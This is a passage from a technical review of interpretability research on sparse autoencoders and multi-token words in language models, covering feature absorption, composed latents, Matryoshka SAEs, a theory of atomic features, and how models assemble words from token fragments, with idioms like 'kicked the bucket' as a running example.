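A basic SAE latent is active when $u_i^\top h + b_i$ is positive, the same rule a linear probe uses. The activations that switch it on therefore fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) use this kind of reasoning in *Projecting Assumptions* to work out which concepts a single latent can isolate in three common designs.

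The basic design, the ReLU SAE, assumes that a flat boundary separates each concept from all the others. The JumpReLU SAE, which keeps a latent at zero until its input passes a learned threshold, makes the same assumption. In a top-$k$ SAE, whether a latent is active depends on how strongly the other latents respond. Its latents respond to wedge-shaped regions, so it assumes that concepts point in different directions from one another. Since $k$ is fixed, it also assumes that every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

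Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial data and report the results in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*. ReLU and JumpReLU latents did badly at picking out a cluster of points that no line could separate from the rest. Top-$k$ SAEs had high reconstruction error on clusters with more than $k$ dimensions. A new design called SpaDE, whose latents respond to an activation's distance from learned reference points, did well in both tests. It also did well on an image model and on a small language model trained on formal languages, but the team didn't test it on a model of ordinary text.

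They conclude that an SAE with the wrong assumptions can miss a concept completely. With idioms, an SAE seems more likely to split the concept across latents. Suppose again that each phrase's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. One ReLU latent could respond only to "kicked the bucket" and another only to "bit the dust", but no single latent could respond to both idioms without also responding to at least one of the literal phrases. An analyst would find a latent for each idiom and none for death. This would describe the layer fairly, because the model wouldn't yet have computed what the two idioms have in common.

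### New combinations of known features

Even when every feature has a direction, recovering the features from an activation can be hard. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that an activation is a sum of feature vectors, and the second is that a linear probe can recover each feature's strength (linear accessibility).

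To see how these come apart, let $a_j$ be the vector for feature $j$, $z_j$ its strength, and $b_i$ the probe for feature $i$. The probe reads

$$b_i^\top h = z_i\, b_i^\top a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\, b_i^\top a_j.$$

The last sum is interference from other features, and it grows as more of them are active. Garg and colleagues prove that if $k$ features may be active at once, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly as $k^2$ for linear recovery and as $k$ for nonlinear methods, ignoring logarithmic factors. These results are for recovering every feature from every sparse combination, so a particular probe may need fewer dimensions.

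Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put numbers into these formulas. For a million features with 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000. (The formulas don't fix the constant factors, so these are only rough magnitudes.)

They then tested whether SAEs and probes can handle familiar features in unfamiliar combinations. They generated artificial activations as sums of known feature vectors, with more features than dimensions. A target feature occurred only with features from one half of the list in training, and with features from the other half in the test. The task was to tell whether the target's strength was above 0.5. A model that had only learned which features usually accompany the target would do well in training but fail the test.

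A classical algorithm called FISTA, which searches for a sparse code separately for each activation, solved the problem when given the true dictionary, with about 97% accuracy on the new combinations. When it also had to learn the dictionary, it beat linear probes on problems with up to 500 features (92% against 83%) but did worse than them on larger problems. SAEs had no consistent advantage over probes at any size.

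Barin Pacela and colleagues have published two conflicting explanations of why the SAEs failed. The abstract of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* in the proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence attributes the failure to the encoder, which applies one fixed rule to every activation. It adds that running a separate search for each activation helps substantially, even with the SAE's own dictionary. The current full text and the abstract of the version listed at the ICML conference instead attribute the failure to the SAE learning the wrong dictionary.

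The experiments in the full text support the dictionary explanation. Barin Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, but recovery didn't improve meaningfully because many of the learned directions were wrong, which a better search can't fix. The encoder can also cause errors. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE's encoder can't always find the right sparse code, even when the problem is solvable.

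It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, classifiers using codes from FISTA with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a top-$k$ SAE and 95.6% for probes. Those tests used ordinary text classification with no held-out combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text.

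New combinations and idioms are different problems. A new combination such as "purple spacecraft" needs only the right reading of existing features. An idiom may need an extra feature, but a common idiom probably appeared many times in the SAE's training data. An SAE could therefore do well on a familiar idiom and badly on an unfamiliar phrase that is perfectly compositional, which is the opposite of what the argument at the start of this section predicts.

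### Changing one feature at a time

An analyst who finds a separate latent for each concept may still be unable to change one concept without changing others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), using generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained SAEs on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, controlling how strongly pairs of concepts were correlated in the training sentences.

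Most latents tracked no more than one concept, though each concept was spread over many latents. By the usual measures, this is good separation. The researchers then set the most influential latent for a concept to five times its maximum value and used probes on the model's last layer to measure what changed. The intended concept became stronger, but so did many others. They define selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on the other concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.32 for ReLU and top-$k$ SAEs. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. A few latents were much more selective.

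When Mueller and colleagues changed two latents at once, the result was still almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in every case they report. So a latent can have effects that are predictable but not specific. If the model stops mentioning a funeral when a "die" latent is weakened, the cause could be that weakening the latent also changed the tone or topic.

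Circuit analysis depends even more on whether effects add up, because it assigns a share of the behaviour to each component. In the invented "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, removing either word destroys the prediction, so adding the two effects would attribute 200% of it to the two words. Restoring either word alone into a random prompt recovers none of the prediction, so the same sum would be 0%. Only changing both words together gives the correct total.

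In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how common such interactions are in real models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed many different subsets, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They then fitted a formula that adds up a fixed effect for each latent. The formula left some variation unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, though often not much. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it typically left about 2% unexplained, compared with 12% when they replaced the latents with random directions spanning the same space.

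The remainder was larger for recalling facts than for copying text or making verbs agree in all three main models. Adding terms for pairs of latents improved predictions of which subsets mattered most in all 18 main comparisons. None of the behaviours involved idioms, whose meaning depends on the words in combination. An analyst studying "kicked the bucket" should therefore ablate the contributions of "kicked" and "bucket" both separately and together, and shouldn't assume that the remainder will be small for idioms because it was small for grammar.

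## When a combination gets its own dictionary entry

An SAE can describe the activation at the end of "kicked the bucket" with one latent for the whole phrase, or with several latents such as "died" and "informal". Both descriptions can reconstruct the activation exactly. Which one the SAE learns depends on reconstruction error and sparsity, and neither measures whether the phrase's meaning follows from its words. An SAE may therefore have a single latent for a compositional phrase and none for an idiom.

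### Coloured shapes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for any coloured shape. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The latent for "blue square" is a composed latent, because it stands for a combination of features that could have had separate latents.

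The composed latent has a lower sparsity penalty. Let $b$ and $s$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "blue" and "square", and suppose that a blue square produces the activation $b + s$. The SAE can write this in two ways:

$$b + s \;=\; 1\cdot b + 1\cdot s \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{b+s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The fraction on the right is a direction of length 1. The activations of the two separate latents sum to 2, while the composed latent's activation is only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the composed latent gives a lower loss. In a top-$k$ SAE, it also frees one of the $k$ places.

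The reduction in summed activation grows with the number of parts. If a phrase always activates the same five perpendicular features, five separate latents have a summed activation of 5, while one composed latent has an activation of about 2.24.

Dictionary size limits how many combinations can have their own latents. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, separate latents take up 200 entries and composed ones 10,000, so an SAE has room for composed latents only for the most common combinations. A composed latent also fits less well when the relative strengths of its features vary. If "blue" has strength 1 and "square" has strength 0.5, the composed latent lowers the summed activation from 1.5 to 1.06 but leaves a squared error of 0.125. This reduces the total loss only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is above about 0.28.

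### A toy experiment

Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that tested this on a very small network. There were four possible features in two groups, like two colours and two shapes, and each input contained one feature from each group. The network had to compress the inputs into two dimensions. It placed the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on these activations mostly learned the diagonal directions, which represent colour–shape pairs.

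In the first version, both features in an input always had the same strength. Readers objected that this puts all the activations on the diagonals, so the pairs are the natural description and the SAE had made no mistake. The experimenters agreed, but when they varied the two strengths independently in the second version, the SAEs learned the pairs even more consistently.

If the two strengths are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the activations of separate latents sum to $\alpha + \beta$, and those of the composed, diagonal latents sum to $\sqrt{2}\max(\alpha,\beta)$. When both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these sums average 1 and about 0.94, so the composed latents have the lower average penalty even though two of them usually have to be active.

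In a third version, three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature. If the network keeps the same layout, the averages become about 0.63 for separate latents and 0.77 for composed ones, so separate latents should now have the lower loss. The SAEs found them more often, but not reliably, so training can evidently end with composed latents even when separate ones would have a lower loss.

The experimenters also tried penalizing latents with similar directions, which didn't help. That makes sense here, because the four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four original directions.

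Leask and colleagues found signs of composition in real dictionaries too. They compared SAEs of different sizes trained on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and found that some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller ones. They also trained a second SAE on the latents' directions, and it broke many of them, including one for Einstein, into interpretable parts. They conclude that there may be no single correct dictionary size and that analysts should try several.

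### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries can also lose general concepts. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one, so a punctuation latent might be replaced by separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but no longer activates on some of the cases it should cover.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responded to "she", "girl" and girls' names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. An analyst who looked only at the general latent might conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a girl's name.

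*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which first described absorption, traces it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activation for the word "short" contains one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word itself. If each direction has its own latent, both latents are active and their activations add up to 2. But if the "short" latent points along the sum of the two directions, the "starts with S" latent can switch off for this word, and the total falls to 1.41. Absorption requires no extra latents, unlike the nine coloured shapes, so it can happen even in a small dictionary.

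Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from four features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. When one specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent switched off whenever the specific feature was present. The other two features were unaffected.

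They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using published SAEs and the task of naming a word's first letter. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S". Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

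Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes over.

Absorption could explain why a latent labelled "death" doesn't activate on "kicked the bucket" even though the model represents death there. If the dictionary has a latent for the idiom, its direction could include the direction for death. An analyst could check by training a probe for death on ordinary sentences and comparing its direction with that of the idiom's latent. Low similarity wouldn't rule out absorption, as the "short" latent shows, so the analyst would also need to measure how strongly the idiom's latent activates and ablate it.

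### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to keep general latents intact. It is named after Russian nesting dolls because it contains several dictionaries, each inside the next. For dictionary sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction errors,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl\|h - \hat{h}^{(m_j)}\bigr\|^2,$$

where $\hat{h}^{(m_j)}$ uses only the first $m_j$ latents. (There is also a small auxiliary term.) In their main experiment, the sizes ran from 2,048 to 65,536.

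Suppose the latent for girls' names is among the first 2,048 and the one for "Lily" comes much later. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation for "Lily" without the later latent, so its reconstruction would get worse if the general latent switched off for "Lily".

On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, while the standard one needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

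Bussmann and colleagues also report less composition, which they measure by taking each latent's highest cosine similarity to any other latent and averaging the results. In the coloured-shapes example, the latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a similarity of 0.5 because they share "blue", while separate colour and shape latents have a similarity of 0. The measure is indirect, though, since a model could give related concepts similar directions without composing either from the other.

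More recent designs are meant to reduce composition further. *C²R* (2026) adds a constraint during training and reports less absorption and composition than Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalizes latents whose directions a small second dictionary can rebuild from a few shared parts. This penalty could remove useful latents for idioms. If the vector for "kicked the bucket" is a sum of other features, the penalty discourages a latent for the idiom, though an analyst may want one because it marks where the idiom occurs.

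It is also unclear how well these methods recover the relations between general and specific concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of SAE on activations from three image encoders. For most kinds, they inferred a hierarchy from how often one latent was active when another was. The latents of the standard top-$k$ SAE already formed sensible groups, but most designs produced only two levels. The exception was a Matryoshka variant that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size. For one encoder, it had about 1,150 latents at the third level or deeper, while no other design had more than about 80.

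They also identified a "soft" form of absorption, in which the general latent stays on but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the all-or-nothing form but remain prone to the soft one. So weak activation of a "death" latent on an idiom doesn't necessarily mean the model represents death weakly there.

In one of the learned groups, swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards fall under a single "pool" latent. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which learned from images paired with text and so placed unrelated things that share a word close together. The SAE found real structure in the activations, but that structure came from the word's spelling rather than a shared meaning.

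### The case for atomic features

Leask and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries will keep producing more composed latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a large enough dictionary should instead recover the separate features, as long as enough latents can be active at once.

They start from a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. They postulate that a model has $M$ features, that each activation is a sum of at most $K$ of them, and that none has a negative strength. The directions must also be distinct enough for the activation to determine which features are present and how strongly. They call these features atomic and ask whether some other dictionary could describe the same activations equally well.

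The answer depends on a condition they call richness. For any choice of $K$ features, there must be inputs that contain those features and no others. The strengths must also vary freely enough that the inputs don't all fall on a few lower-dimensional slices of the space. If the features are rich, then:

- no dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents;
- a dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once;
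- a dictionary with exactly $M$ latents and at most $K$ active must consist of the atomic features themselves.

The coloured-shapes example is consistent with this because it isn't rich. Richness would require inputs that are both red and blue and have no shape. The dictionary of nine combinations can describe every input with one active latent only because such inputs never occur.

Peng and colleagues give an intuitive version of the argument. Suppose you see a tree beside a sidewalk from your window every day. With a very small vocabulary, you might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word in the dictionary and another in each description. But to describe a tree on its own, you would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to use both words. Your vocabulary would then be as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and your description of a lone tree would be longer. The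 argument works only if you sometimes see the tree or the sidewalk without the other.

### What smaller dictionaries recover

Real dictionaries are probably too small to hold all of a model's atomic features. The "recovery principle" covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs in which feature $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these fractions for all features beyond the $m$ most common. A well-trained dictionary of size $m$ that allows $K$ active latents recovers feature $i$ if

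$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary or the number of features. The most common features come first, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones.

This theorem replaces richness with a weaker condition on the training data. Whenever one feature is present, any other given feature must be absent at least some fixed fraction of the time. If two features always occur together, no method can use those data to tell them apart.

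Under the theory, many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on embeddings of about 90 million texts from two models that each turn a whole text into a single vector. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of latents for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary.

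That threshold is rather low for telling parts from combinations. The composed direction for "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with "blue", so the two would count as a match. But Peng and colleagues also compared which inputs activated the latents, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. If a third of all inputs are blue and a third of those are square, the on/off patterns of "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of only 0.5. On this test, 60% and 66% of the latents still had a match in every larger dictionary, which is better evidence for the theory.

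In larger dictionaries, with 32,768 latents, the share of directions that persisted fell to 48% and 39%. This is compatible with the theory, since larger dictionaries contain more rare features, but much of a large dictionary remains unexplained.

Dictionaries trained on different collections of text should also share features. Between 26% and 59% of their directions matched across pairs of collections, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

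The third prediction concerns general and specific features. These don't meet the recovery principle's condition, because the specific feature never occurs without the general one. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version of the principle for families in which one general feature always accompanies one of several specific ones. It guarantees that latents are active on the right inputs, but not that they have the right directions. In tests on word prefixes, places and species, dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents best recovered both general and specific categories.

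For words beginning with "a", the general latent disappeared and then returned as the dictionary grew. With 512 latents, one latent responded to at least 88% of the words in each of the "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as" groups. With 2,048, the closest latent still responded to the "ah" words but to only 24–39% of the words in each of the other groups, and those groups' own latents had absorbed part of the "a" direction. With 131,072, a general latent again responded to at least 93% of each group.

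The larger dictionaries also allowed more active latents, 128 instead of 32, so dictionary size may not have been the cause. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents too. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents.

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in their setup, while Peng and colleagues expect it to go away, because their proofs make different assumptions about how strong the specific feature can be relative to the general one. If the specific feature is never stronger, an SAE can move some of the general feature's activation into the specific latent without making anything negative. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, every feature had strength 1, so the general latent could drop exactly to zero. Peng and colleagues allow the specific feature to be stronger,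 so the same change would require a negative activation for some inputs, which an SAE can't produce. Which assumption is more accurate probably varies from feature to feature, and researchers could measure this.

The experiments also bear only indirectly on idioms, because an embedding model's single vector represents a whole text, while an analyst studying an idiom usually looks at the residual stream at one token. Peng and colleagues call residual streams a natural next test.

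### Fixed expressions

Whether an idiom is an atomic feature depends on the model, and Peng and colleagues' theorems don't determine it. If a model represents "kick the bucket" with a direction of its own, the idiom should eventually get its own latent. The model might instead represent it as a sum of "died" and "informal", in which case the idiom should get its own latent only in dictionaries that are too small or too sparse.

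The data easily meets the conditions for some of the features involved. People kick many things other than buckets, and most mentions of buckets don't involve kicking. "Died" also occurs in sentences without either word. So the data can separate these three features, even though the idiom's wording is fixed.

A feature for the idiom itself is harder to recover. If the activation at "bucket" also contains features for "kick" and "bucket", then the idiom's feature never occurs without them, which violates the recovery principle's condition. The version for general and specific features doesn't apply either, because it assumes each specific feature belongs to a single general one, and the idiom would belong to two. A good SAE might still recover the idiom's feature, but neither theorem guarantees it.

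Some expressions are even more rigid. Modern English speakers rarely use "kith" outside "kith and kin". A model might have one feature for the word and another for the phrase, but the two would occur in practically the same places. An SAE can't distinguish two features from one using such data, however large its dictionary is.

An analyst could therefore test an idiom's latent by training a series of larger dictionaries with enough active latents and checking whether it persists once "died" and "informal" have latents of their own. If it breaks up, it was probably a composed latent, while persistence is some evidence that the model represents the idiom separately. The test is least informative for the most rigid expressions, such as "kith and kin", because their latents would persist whether or not the model represents them separately.

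Even a persistent latent for a whole phrase isn't evidence that the phrase's meaning is non-compositional. In the largest dictionary for one of the embedding models, the example texts for one latent all repeat the food-label notice "Percent Daily Values are based on a 2,000 calorie diet". Anyone who knows the words can understand that sentence. It presumably has its own latent because it occurs so often in the same form.

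Rare idioms have the opposite problem. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$. Then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the recovery principle covers only about the first $\sqrt{m/C}$ features. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, that is at most about 360 if $C$ is at least 1. Simulated dictionaries recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, so the bound is very cautious. But an idiom is unlikely to be among a model's few hundred most common features, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a latent for it, even if the model represents it as an atomic feature.

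## Words split into several tokens

The tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, a language model from Meta, splits "northeastern" into the four tokens "_n", "ort", "he" and "astern", where the underscore stands for a space. The word is compositional in English, since people who know "north" and "east" can work out what it means. But neither of those words is among the tokens, and "he" and "astern" (a nautical word for "behind") are misleading. The model therefore has to learn the tokens as a unit, as with "Ein" and "stein". Split words are far more common than idioms, which makes them easier to study in large numbers.

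Detokenization turns such fragments into a representation of the whole word. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that it is the first of four processing stages that language models share.

### Token erasure

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) provided the first detailed evidence in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, the next token, or one of the three previous tokens from the vector at a single position. If the probe for the previous token succeeds at "astern", a linear classifier can still recover "he" from the vector there.

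At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes for the current and earlier tokens lost accuracy rapidly in the early layers. This rapid loss didn't happen at other positions. The first and middle tokens of names showed a smaller drop, and at single-token names, the probes could still read the previous token nearly 100% of the time. The effect seems to come from combining tokens rather than from names as such.

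Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure, which may be too strong. They trained the probes on tokens of all kinds, so their accuracy would also fall if the model kept the fragments but stored them differently at the ends of words.

They then used the effect to score any sequence of tokens. Let $\delta(t,i)$ be the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token $i$ places away, so that $i=-1$ means the previous token. The erasure score of a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$ is

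$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Bigl(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Bigr),$$

where $s(t,i)$ is $+1$ if the predicted token lies inside the sequence and $-1$ if it lies before it. For "northeastern", the formula combines nine drops, adding six and subtracting three. The subtraction penalizes sequences that start too late. The tokenizer splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary", for example, and if the vector at "g" loses "Cal", the score of "gary" goes down.

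An algorithm then cut documents into their highest-scoring sequences, which should be the units that the model treats as words. From 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. For Llama-3-8b, it recovered about 900, and only about 5% of those were multi-token words or names. Even for Llama-2-7b, it found only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles. Erasure is clear on average, but the score detects individual words poorly.

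Some of the apparent errors may be real units, but nobody has an independent list of a model's units to check them against. Llama-3-8b's vocabulary has four times as many tokens, so it has fewer words to assemble from several tokens, and its list includes common compositional phrases like "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding".

### The inner lexicon

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, argue that models have an inner lexicon, a stock of words they can recognize beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. They first compared 10,000 real words of two to four tokens with nonwords made by shuffling the tokens among the words, keeping endings like "ing" at the end. They used a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using Llama-2-7b's vector at the last token. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89% at layer 13. At the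 second-to-last token, it reached only 61%, so familiar token sequences alone don't explain the result.

They next tested whether the last vector identifies the particular word by splitting words that are normally single tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". By layer 15, the vector at the last fragment was closer to the original word's input vector than to any other token's in more than 80% of cases. When they introduced a typo instead of splitting the word cleanly, this happened for about 40% of words.

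A word like "northeastern" has no input vector of its own to compare with. For such words, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from the best layers, between 5 and 7, Llama-2-7b reproduced all the tokens of the word in 64% of cases, even though it had never received such vectors as input. The tokens must therefore be recoverable from the last token's vector, even if linear probes can't find them. Presumably the vector identifies the word, and later layers can recover its spelling.

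This failed for 22.6% of the words, no matter which layer the vectors came from. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the inner lexicon, but the model may also represent some of them in a form that doesn't work as an input.

They also tested whether the model needs the assembled word. They split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that pointed towards the whole word. This affected only about 5% of layers, but the share of words that could be recovered fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had almost no effect. When they did the same with split country names, the model's accuracy at naming capitals fell from 88% to 41%. Random removals lowered it to 74%.

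### How the fragments combine

Busigin and Pinter (2026) give the most detailed account of the mechanism in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They too split words that are normally single tokens, and they measure success by the cosine similarity between the vector at the last fragment and the vector for the intact word, taken near the end of the model. In Llama-2-7b, the most likely next token was the same as for the intact word in 78% of the most successful fifth of splits, but in only 24% of the least successful fifth.

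The model can handle a word worse when it is split into meaningful pieces than when it is split into meaningless ones. It handles "advanced" well as "ad" plus "vanced", but not as "advance" plus "d", which it continues with "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". Similarly, "shown" works as "sh" plus "own" but fails as "show" plus "n". These cases are extreme, but they show that the model doesn't simply build words from the parts a linguist would identify.

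To find out how the pieces combine, Busigin and Pinter built thousands of pairs in which one split succeeds and the other fails. In one set, the two words share their second token, as in "po-or" (which succeeds) and "err-or" (which fails). The difference must come from the first token, and only attention can bring that information to the second position. Patching the attention output at Layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the final vector towards "poor". On average, such patches closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. In ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same patch had about an eighth of the effect.

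In the other set, the words share their first token, as in "fo-lder", which succeeds, and "fo-od", which fails. Patching the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output at Layer 1 closed 53%. The process therefore has two stages:

1. Attention brings information about the earlier token to the last position.
2. The MLP combines this information with the last token to produce a representation of the word.

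The three attention heads that contribute most write vectors that point only very slightly towards the whole word's input vector (average cosine similarity 0.05), so attention doesn't produce a complete representation of the word. The heads' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. One head alone closed 17% of the gap and the other two closed 7%, but all three together closed 39%.

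In longer words, the middle tokens relay information from the first token to the last. Two-token words were 80% of the way to success by Layer 2, and six-token words by Layer 6. When Busigin and Pinter disrupted all the middle positions of five-token words at once, the damage was 1.6 times the total from disrupting each position separately, because intact positions partly compensate for a disrupted one.

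Both stages appeared in all twelve models tested, which came from eight families. The number of layers depended on how the model represents the order of tokens. The process took one to five layers in models with rotary encoding, which gives attention heads direct access to the distance between two tokens, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position in the text.

It is less clear whether the MLP looks up a stored word, as Kaplan and colleagues suggest, or computes it in a more continuous way. Busigin and Pinter argue against a lookup because the result improved smoothly as they scaled the MLP's output up from zero to its normal size. But scaling the output doesn't change how the MLP produced it. Gradually adding a stored vector could also improve the result smoothly, so the experiment seems compatible with both views.

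A simple probe can predict early on whether a split will succeed. Busigin and Pinter used the difference between the average vectors of successful and failed splits as the probe's direction, taking the vectors at Layer 2 for Llama-2-7b. They report the probe's AUROC, the probability that a random successful split scores higher than a random failed one. For Llama-2-7b, it was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. Across all twelve models, the ranges were 0.76 to 0.94 and 0.86 to 0.99, respectively. The probe had to separate only the best fifth of splits from the worst fifth, so it would probably do worse on the splits in between.

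The main limitation is that the method needs an intact version of each word for comparison, so all these words normally have their own token. The method can't be applied to words that the tokenizer always splits, such as "northeastern". Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in words of this kind, and their results fit the same account. In the first few layers, the last token of such a word attends to the preceding token more than a single-token word does, and in later layers it attends to it less.

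Models can assemble words from single letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split into characters and checked whether the usual tokens became readable in the internal vectors. At the best layer, about 96% of these tokens were readable in Gemma-2-9B, and between 51% and 71% in the other two models. Removing the directions for these tokens made the models' answers much worse when the removal started in early layers, but had little effect when it started in later ones.

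The number of tokens a model recovers doesn't explain why some models lose less accuracy than others when text is split into characters. Qwen2.5-7B recovered fewer tokens than Llama-3.2-3B, but its accuracy fell by only 2 to 9 percentage points, compared with 31 to 36 points for the Llama model.

### Adding up the fragments

If a word's vector were a sum of its fragments' vectors, there would be no interaction between the fragments to explain. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tested whether this holds for 3,432 words that have their own token but can also be split into two, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit". For each model, they ran the two fragments through separately, added the resulting vectors, and applied a rotation learned from other words. They then checked whether the nearest whole-word vector was the original word's.

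Summing the fragments' vectors worked well in Gemma 2 and Aya, a multilingual model. In Llama 3, it worked only moderately at the input and hardly at all in later layers. When the fragments went through the model together, the sum also worked well in Llama 3's middle layers. But by then, the vector at the second fragment may already represent the whole word, so this result isn't good evidence that the word is a sum of independent parts.

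In all the models, the sum fitted words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared" and "hotpot", better than root words such as "progress". One would expect this if words without meaningful parts have larger interaction terms. The comparison is rough, though, because the tokens often don't match the meaningful parts.

### Copying words and copying tokens

After a model has assembled a word, it can also copy the word as a unit. The evidence comes from induction heads, attention heads that help a model repeat earlier text. The familiar kind copies one token at a time, but *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second kind, concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names.

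To find these heads, the researchers used prompts in which a passage of random tokens occurs twice, followed each time by a word such as "waxwing" (three tokens: "w", "ax" and "wing"). They took a head's output just before the second "waxwing" and patched it into a run where the word hadn't appeared earlier. Then they measured whether "ax" became more likely one step later. A head that copies only the next token would make "w" more likely, so an effect on "ax" suggests that the head carries the whole word. The heads they found tend to attend to the last token of a word, where detokenization assembles it.

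Ablating Llama-2-7b's main concept induction heads made it worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. After its main token induction heads were ablated instead, it could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate. It could copy lists of ordinary English words in both cases, because either kind of head is enough for that.

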